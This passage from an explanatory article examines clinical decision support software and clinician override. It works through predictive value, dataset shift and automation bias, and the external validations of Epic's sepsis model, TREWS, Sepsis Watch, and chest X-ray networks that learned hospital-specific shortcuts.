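# Clinical decision support with clinician override: dataset shift, spurious correlates and over-trust in medical AI

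## What clinical decision support is and where the clinician can overrule it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a warning, score, finding or recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades. Newer versions use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases. They read scans, estimate how likely a patient is to get worse, and answer a doctor's questions in ordinary prose. A doctor or nurse can usually override the software, which means deciding not to follow its advice. Much of the case for using imperfect software on patients rests on the expectation that clinicians will catch its mistakes and override them.

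How well a clinician can overrule the software depends on the workflow. A clinician who examines the patient before seeing the software's answer can compare it with their own findings, while one who meets only the patients the software picked out has no chance to notice those it missed. Both will find it hard to override an error that looks just like good advice.

### From drug warnings to language models

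The oldest kind of decision support follows rules that people wrote. When a doctor orders a drug, the program compares it with the patient's other prescriptions and displays a warning if the combination is on a list of dangerous ones. Doctors can judge such a warning from their own knowledge. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that physicians override these warnings about half the time. That figure does not show whether they are right to do so. Many of the warnings may be trivial, or doctors may have stopped reading them because of alert fatigue, a loss of attention that sets in when most alerts are false or unhelpful.

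Programs that read medical images mostly use neural networks, which developers train on large collections of labelled scans. Given a new scan, the program may mark a suspicious spot, return a probability of disease, or move the scan up the queue. The last of these is a form of triage, which means sorting patients or images by urgency or risk to decide whom a clinician looks at first, how closely, and sometimes which clinician looks. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reported in November the clearance of a recent product that does this for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. One of the nine findings is a perforated bowel. Neural networks typically don't explain how they reached an answer. A radiologist who sees nothing where the software has marked an abnormality therefore has to wonder whether the mistake is their own or the software's,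 as the journal editor Charles Kahn told Knowable Magazine.

Risk scores use the patient's record instead of an image. The program combines vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses into one number, and an alert goes out when that number exceeds a threshold the hospital has chosen. Language models, the newest kind, take free text and return free text, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a criticism of a treatment plan. They can give different answers to similar questions and make up information that looks entirely credible, two of the risks listed in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

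The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology and 154 in cardiology. IntuitionLabs found the same total in the latest update, in which the most recent decision is dated 29 June. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the change log of its device centre, dates that update to 4 September 2026. According to Mesko, none of these devices uses generative AI or a language model, so doctors who consult a language model today are using something the FDA has not authorised as a medical device.

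The count is a floor. The FDA finds its entries mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries, as AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* explains, and the list leaves out software that falls outside device regulation, a point that GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) makes. (Which software escapes is a matter of US law.)

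A device can be on the list without anyone having tested it together with its users. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices came through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and needs no new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device cleared up to early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had looked at outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital for three of those.

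### The oversight points

An oversight point is a step in the workflow where a person can check, change or stop the software's output. Five arrangements cover most of medicine, listed here from most to least human control.

1. The clinician decides first and then sees the AI. A radiologist records a reading, opens the software's result and may revise. An independent judgement exists before the advice can influence it.
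2. The clinician sees the case and the AI's answer together. The marks are already on the scan, or appear on the live video, while the doctor is still looking.
3. The clinician reviews only what the AI selects. An alert or a sorted queue brings some patients forward, and the others get a lighter look or none.
4. The clinician learns of it afterwards. The software books a follow-up scan, say, and someone reads the log the next day. An override now has to undo something.
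5. The clinician is absent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, describes a trial of this kind in 900 people with diabetes: a system that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage found 87.2% of those who had it and cleared 90.7% of those who did not, with no specialist checking the images on the spot.

Arrangements further down the list save labour, which is often the reason to buy the software. The first saves none, because the clinician does the whole job and then reads the advice. Sánchez nevertheless favours the habit behind it, called calibrated reliance. Clinicians who work this way come to the software with their own idea of what is wrong, weigh its answer alongside the other evidence, and look into the matter further if it contradicts them. In the opposite pattern, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring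 to it. The scheme is conceptual, and Sánchez says explicitly that nobody has yet shown that either pattern changes patient outcomes.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in devices, which suggests a similar scale. The paper is not guidance and is not binding. One axis of the scale is the harm that follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the steps on the other axis: information that directs no action, information that does, supervised action, and fully autonomous action. These steps differ slightly from the list above because they describe what the software does rather than when a person looks. A risk score may be informational and still belong at the third oversight point, if staff only go to see the patients with high scores.

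A clinician can accept the advice, override it, or defer the decision. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) uses these three responses and reviews how designers push people towards one or another. A soft stop asks for an extra click or a short reason before the clinician can go on. A hard stop prevents the clinician from going on, and often drives staff to unsafe workarounds. In the paper's own simulation of mental health diagnosis, a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's advice by 23%. However, the clinicians were software, and the program's rules turned any override below a set probability into an acceptance, so the rules at least partly determined the direction of that result.

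### Measuring a test

Studies of these systems often report sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the system flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It matters most to a clinician responding to an alert because it gives the chance that the alert is correct.

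Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. For example, two hospitals might each use a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 patients.

| | 40 of 1,000 are sick | 100 of 1,000 are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 24 | 60 |
| Sick and missed | 16 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged | 96 | 90 |
| Healthy and unflagged | 864 | 810 |
| Positive predictive value | 24 / 120 = 20% | 60 / 150 = 40% |

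The test is the same in both columns, but four in five alerts are false in the first hospital and three in five in the second. A doctor who moved from one to the other would need to change how much weight to give an alert. Most diseases are uncommon in most groups of patients, so the first column is more typical. Better sensitivity would hardly help there. A test that caught all 40 sick patients would still have a predictive value of only 29%, because the false alarms come from the 960 healthy patients. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would increase the predictive value to 71%.

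The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to models that give a score. It is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Developers like it because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it does not show how many alerts clinicians will have to handle. Doubling every score does not change the AUROC, but it may multiply the number of alerts at a fixed threshold.

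### Dataset shift and spurious correlates

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. There are several kinds, and they cause different problems.

The patient mix can differ. A model built in a city teaching hospital may be used elsewhere on older patients, or on patients at an earlier stage of disease whose signs are fainter, and its sensitivity may fall. The frequency of the disease can also differ. If nothing else does, as in the table, sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the predictive value changes. Measurement can differ too, because another scanner or laboratory method, or movement by the patient, produces different inputs for the same patient. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved.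 The relation between signs and disease can also change. Before 2020, a cough, a fever and shadows on both lungs suggested influenza or a bacterial pneumonia, and a few months later the same picture often meant COVID-19. A model trained on the earlier years would have detected the signs correctly but attributed them to the wrong disease.

A spurious correlate is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose dermatologists lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them before taking a photograph. A model trained on those photographs can score well by detecting rulers. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is hard to notice where the model was developed, because the shortcut works there as long as dermatologists keep using rulers this way. The shortcut fails in a clinic where nobody uses a ruler, or where everybody does. Researchers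 usually detect the problem through external validation, which means testing the model on patients from places or periods not used to build it.

A clinician at the bedside may well notice that a recommendation does not fit the patient, but a slow decline in accuracy shows only across hundreds of patients, a distinction Sánchez also draws. Few hospitals seem to be tracking accuracy on that scale. ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, reports that hospitals lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools perform as intended. The FDA has hired ECRI to collect twelve months of data on the question.

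### How much error an override removes

Automation bias is over-trust in automated advice. It can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice, which is an error of commission, as when a radiologist reports a tumour that is not there because the software marked one. A radiologist who misses a bleed in the brain because the software did not flag it has made an error of omission, which Knowable Magazine calls "automation complacency". Under-reliance is the opposite fault of rejecting or discounting correct advice. Kottler says it starts when the software makes a silly mistake that no human would make, and the radiologist concludes that it is not smart and dismisses what it gets right as well.

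For a yes/no decision a short formula puts the two faults together. Let e be the AI's error rate, a the share of its wrong advice that the clinician accepts, and r the share of its right advice that the clinician rejects. Then

final error = e × a + (1 − e) × r

When the software raises no alert, this counts here as advice that nothing is wrong. Suppose an AI errs in 10% of cases, and a clinician accepts half of its wrong advice and rejects only 5% of its correct advice. In 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong 100 times, and the clinician accepts 50 of those errors. The AI is right 900 times, and the clinician wrongly overrides it in 45 of those cases. That makes 95 errors, or 9.5%, compared with 100 for the software alone. The overrides reduce the total by only five errors, even though the clinician catches half of the AI's mistakes and rarely rejects correct advice.

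Rearranging the formula shows that overriding reduces errors only when r is below e × (1 − a) / (1 − e). This limit on mistaken rejections falls as the software becomes more accurate. It is 5.6% in the example, but only about 1% for an AI that errs in 2% of cases. With that AI, the same clinician would raise the final error rate to 5.9%, nearly three times the software's error rate alone.

The hope is that humans and software err on different patients. Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the nodules on chest scans, while radiologists find 90%, and expects the radiologist to catch some of the 5% that the tool missed. If the two missed nodules independently, the radiologist would find nine in ten of those, and the pair would overlook one nodule in 200. They would probably miss more than that, because a nodule that is hard for one may be hard for the other, and seeing the software's answer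 can lower the radiologist's suspicion, as experiments with deliberately wrong advice in breast screening have found.

Hospitals could roughly estimate *a* from their own records. Kottler's rule is to talk to any radiologist who accepts the AI's result 99 times in 100 when the tool is known to be 95% accurate. Five of those hundred results were wrong and the radiologist rejected at most one, so they accepted at least four of the five, which makes *a* at least 80%. Training might lower *a*, but in a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training in AI and 11% had received a lot.

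There is also evidence that correct advice goes unused. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of physicians was well within chance. It is unclear from these scores whether the physicians with access rejected good answers or never asked for them.

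The formula compares the clinician and software together with the software alone, so it does not measure how much the software helps the clinician. A clinician who would have been wrong 15% of the time unaided improves considerably by ending at 9.5%. The formula also treats all errors as equal, which matters most at the third oversight point. In the earlier example of a hospital with 40 sick patients in 1,000, the test makes 112 errors: 96 false alarms and 16 misses. If a clinician reviews the 120 flagged patients and judges every one correctly, the error rate falls from 11.2% to 1.6%. All 16 missed patients are still missed, because a is 100% for anyone the software did not flag.

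## Sepsis alerts that perform differently in each hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague and common to many other illnesses, so doctors often recognise sepsis late. Software that monitors every patient continuously might help. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems includes in its electronic patient record.

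The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, it uses about 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital visits and medication orders. The first version, which Epic released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

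When the score reaches a threshold, the software sends an alert. Karandeep Singh, who evaluated the model at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, and that many hospitals set the threshold at 5 or 6. If the scores are accurate, a patient who triggers an alert at 6 probably does not have sepsis but is worth checking. A clinician checks the patient and can dismiss the alert. This is the third oversight point, where staff review only what the software selects, so they receive no alert to review for a septic patient with a score of 4.

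### Michigan's test of the first version

Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues compared Epic's sepsis scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers considered their study the first independent validation of the tool, which 170 Epic customers were already using.

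At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, which is a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 septic patients, or 67%. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. (The journal first printed 15 for this last figure, and a correction, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), changed it to 8.)

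The alerts could have helped only some of the 843 patients, because clinicians gave most of them antibiotics in good time. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183, or about one in every 38 patients the model flagged. These 183 were 7% of all septic patients, though some press accounts wrongly describe them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed.

### Where the vendor's higher figures came from

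The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh traces the tool's lower accuracy to the labels Epic used in development. Epic counted a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It also set the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on such labels predicts which patients doctors will treat for sepsis and when, and doctors sometimes miss sepsis. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty calculation, but said the two sides had measured different things.

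The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the order is a spurious correlate, like the clues that let an X-ray model recognise which hospital an image came from. This one is awkward because it comes from the doctor who is supposed to check the software. If the score rises because the doctor ordered antibiotics, the alert gives the doctor no new information, and the doctor's agreement does not independently confirm it.

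Jenna Wiens, Donna Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the model's accuracy depended on such clues, using its scores for 77,000 adults at the same hospital (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood. The model seemed to identify sepsis mainly after doctors already suspected it.

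Epic disputed the 2021 results. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. Epic argued that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said that hospitals must tune the tool before using it, and that in real time the tool would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic rejected the complaint about secrecy as well, saying that customers can see the full formula.

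The point about thresholds is right about false alarms, but it cannot explain the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would also have cut the share of septic patients caught to below a third. Epic's stronger argument is about how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hospital that defined sepsis by diagnostic codes measured an AUROC of 0.83 for the same version, which matches the top of Epic's range. The result also shows how much the model's apparent accuracy depended on who labelled the patients.

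The model also performed poorly at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for the first version from 11 sites and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so none reached even the bottom of Epic's range. Nine of the 11 sites came from one study of neighbouring hospitals. According to Malcom's summary of that study, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more frequent and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis is presumably harder to pick out among patients who already look ill.

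The same meta-analysis covers other Epic tools, and not all of them show the gap. The Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive care or death, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic reported. The End-of-Life Care Index had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, compared with the 0.89 that Epic reported.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines a suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can tune the new version's parameters on data from their own past patients before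 switching it on.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all done this tuning. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large teaching hospital, Emory a group of six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth a public safety-net hospital in Cleveland. To compare the sites at the same sensitivity, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset, then counted the false alarms.

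| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and positive predictive values between 7% and 14%. The second version also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

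The differences between hospitals remained large. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, yet its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model detects sepsis better in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it on a ward after days of treatment for something else. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one Boston health system, where the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are sickest.

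Some septic patients never enter these figures. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. They made up 10% of the septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If the alert catches 60% of the remaining 70% at Michigan, it reaches about 42% of all septic patients there. (Many of those excluded were probably obviously ill on arrival, when a doctor hardly needs an alert.)

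The sepsis label also depends on what clinicians did. When researchers compute Sepsis-3 from records, they count an infection only if a clinician ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and if the model also missed that patient, the miss counts as a correct result. The alerts may also have affected the labels, since all four systems were using the new version during the study and an alert can prompt the culture and antibiotics that later make the patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

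Dutta and colleagues avoided that second problem by running the model silently on 198,494 encounters, with no clinician seeing the scores. The AUROC varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that the US government uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under one that public health officials use to count cases. At one fixed threshold, roughly one flagged patient in nine had sepsis by the first definition, and one in 17 by the last. They also found a hint that the model still depended partly on doctors' own suspicions. Using only scores from before the first order for lactate, a test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUROC under Sepsis-3 to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at cultures or antibiotics instead caused no similar drop.

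According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Three months earlier, Epic had reported 78 organisations on the second version and 125 on the first.

### One hospital's threshold at another

In the table, the score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases ranges from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, septic patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36 would no longer trigger an alert, and the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Staff might well take the drop in alerts for an improvement, and the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time because the missed patients would produce no alert to question. If Emory used Michigan's threshold, it would catch more than 60% of its cases but would also receive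 alerts for all the patients scoring from 14 to 36, most of whom do not have sepsis. Its nurses would notice the extra alerts within days.

Scores do not carry over from one hospital to another, partly because each hospital's copy of the model is tuned separately and has its own parameters. A score of 30 in Oregon and a score of 30 at Emory therefore come from somewhat different calculations. The new version's score also does not represent a percentage risk, whereas the first version's did, according to Singh. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

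A single threshold may not suit even one hospital. In the Boston data, a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all patients, catching 82% of sepsis cases and flagging 21% of encounters. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, which still flagged more than a third of them. Epic recommends starting an evaluation at 25, which would be too high to catch 60% of cases at Michigan and lower than Emory needs.

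### The same hospitals in a different month

Accuracy also changes over time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first version's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems around the arrival of COVID-19 in spring 2020. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold of 6. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert increased from 9% to 21%.

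Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which reduced the number of healthier patients. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in the number of alerts. If the missing patients had all been people without alerts, the daily count would have stayed at 953 and the share would have risen only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker, or from patients whom the model scored differently because COVID-19 resembles sepsis.

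If the new patients were at higher risk, the model was working and the hospitals had more emergencies. If the model was mistaking a viral illness for bacterial sepsis, this was harmful dataset shift, and its alerts had become less trustworthy. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot show which explanation is right. They add that even a correct alert might have led to the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

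Nurses at Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. This was also an override, made by the institution. No nurse could have judged at the bedside whether the alerts were reliable, because a high score in a patient with COVID-19 looks like a reasonable cause for concern. The pause required many complaints and someone with the authority to switch the alerts off. It also stopped alerts for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis.

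### How many alerts for each case

The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on what counts as a correct alert. At the four health systems that tested the second version, staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find one that preceded sepsis at any time during the stay. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours counts, the range is 21 to 35. At ten minutes per patient, evaluating 21 to 35 alerts would take between three and a half and nearly six hours for each case. Wong and colleagues suggest counting sepsis at any time during the stay for less urgent decisions, such as putting a patient on a watch list.

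A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on the method of counting, and most published figures use the more flattering one. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They first took one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

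The hourly figures better reflect the experience of a nurse, who gets alerts one at a time and doesn't know which will turn out to have the highest score. The first method also favours the model because most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm. Their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis. The gap between the two methods probably depends on the hospital. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with a different model in intensive care units in Berlin and got similar AUROCs. Moving the model to a new country did hurt its performance, with an AUROC of 0.84 on American patients and 0.67 on German ones.

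Hospitals often reduce excessive alerts by having the software suppress further alerts for the same patient for a set period, such as eight hours, after each one. Wong and colleagues calculated that this would considerably reduce the number of alerts, but that those remaining would be no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour suppression period made performance worse, lowering their hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay. A nurse may be right to dismiss it, but the suppression that follows can block a later, correct alert.

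An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are dismissing the right alerts. If 12 of 100 alerts are correct, as in the 2021 Michigan study, a nurse who judged each one perfectly would dismiss 88. A nurse who dismissed 88 at random would have the same override rate, but would on average dismiss the alerts for ten or eleven of the 12 septic patients. The same problem applies to Langlotz's figure of about half for drug warnings. Overriding half would be too few if nine in ten warnings were trivial, and alarming if nine in ten were serious. To tell the difference, somebody has to check what happened to the patients in a sample of dismissed alerts.

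The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* mentions that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. This looks like alert fatigue, but a similar share of alerts were correct at Michigan, so the figure alone doesn't show whether staff acknowledged the correct ones.

### Systems that report fewer deaths

Clinicians at Johns Hopkins also reject most of the sepsis alerts they receive, although their system has the best reputation in the field. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) screened 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years and raised 31,591 alerts. That is about 7% of encounters, compared with the 18% of hospitalisations that Epic's first version flagged at Michigan. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the TREWS alerts,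 most within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. TREWS caught 82% of the sepsis cases.

Part of the explanation is that TREWS alerts clinicians later. At clinicians' request, the developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, which gives up some warning time but avoids many false alarms. The clinician then has to enter a judgement on a dedicated page in the record, so the hospital can see which alerts staff considered and what they decided. The 38% may partly reflect automation bias, because the clinicians who confirmed sepsis had just read an alert suggesting it, and that may have persuaded some of them.

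Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, relays its alerts to physicians through a nurse. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a model that refreshes its data every hour and estimates whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the results in a separate web application that lists the patients in the emergency department. The nurse telephones the emergency physician about those at high risk, and the physician decides on treatment. The physician therefore hears from a colleague who has already looked at the case. The caseload is also modest. During a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

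Duke also has an easier task because sepsis is common among its patients. By its own definition, more than 20% of the adults admitted through its emergency department develop it. At that rate, even an average model would produce mostly tolerable alerts. As evidence of benefit to patients, the review of the pilot cites better compliance with treatment standards, but the percentages it quotes are from before the launch, so they cannot show an improvement.

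*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The study did not assign patients to a prompt or late response, although some accounts call it a trial. The timing depended on clinicians' decisions and circumstances. A doctor may respond quickly to a patient with textbook sepsis, who also responds well to antibiotics, and hesitate over a frail patient with five other conditions, who is more likely to die regardless of treatment. A ward with enough nurses answers alerts sooner and also gives better care in other ways. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if they were recorded. Every patient in the comparison had a TREWS alert, so the study cannot show what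 would have happened without TREWS.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes for 6,217 septic patients before and after two San Diego emergency departments switched on an alert that went to nurses. This design includes patients treated without the alert, but it has a weakness peculiar to sepsis. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis finds milder cases, which are less often fatal, so mortality among septic patients drops even if the alert saves nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model.

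*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports results from a children's hospital system before and after nurses began to receive alerts. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 septic children (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), a fall in the mortality rate that could be due to chance. Meanwhile, the share of visits in which staff identified sepsis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%. Children did receive fluids about 17 minutes sooner.

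Only randomisation removes these doubts, and few studies in this field are randomised. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 review, found 36 studies of automated sepsis alerts, of which six were randomised. This shortage is a reason for caution about *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 studies in which the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. A more recent review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), includes a randomised trial of a machine learning alert at a hospital in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but weaker evidence about survival, which depends on whether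 the patients who got antibiotics sooner were ones who needed them.

The other trial tested the Epic model itself. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth randomised emergency patients to care with or without its alerts, which went to both the treating clinician and a pharmacist. MetroHealth reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was published in 2022, so it used the first version of the model. Its results are compatible with that version's poor performance at Michigan. Tarabichi and a colleague later measured an AUROC of 0.77 for the same version in a safety-net emergency department, compared with 0.63 at Michigan, and a pharmacist who sees the alert can prepare antibiotics while the doctor is still deciding. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether patients did better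 with the second version.

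## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used a clue from the doctor's own orders. A neural network that reads X-rays can learn spurious correlates from image details that a radiologist ignores, such as the style of a letter in the corner or the way one hospital's machines compress the image.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

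Developers usually test a network on images they held back from the training collection. These come from the same hospitals, so any shortcut the network learned still works on them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first study of whether X-ray networks also work at other hospitals. They rebuilt CheXNet, whose developers had described its pneumonia detection as "radiologist-level", and trained and tested it on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana.

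Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility.

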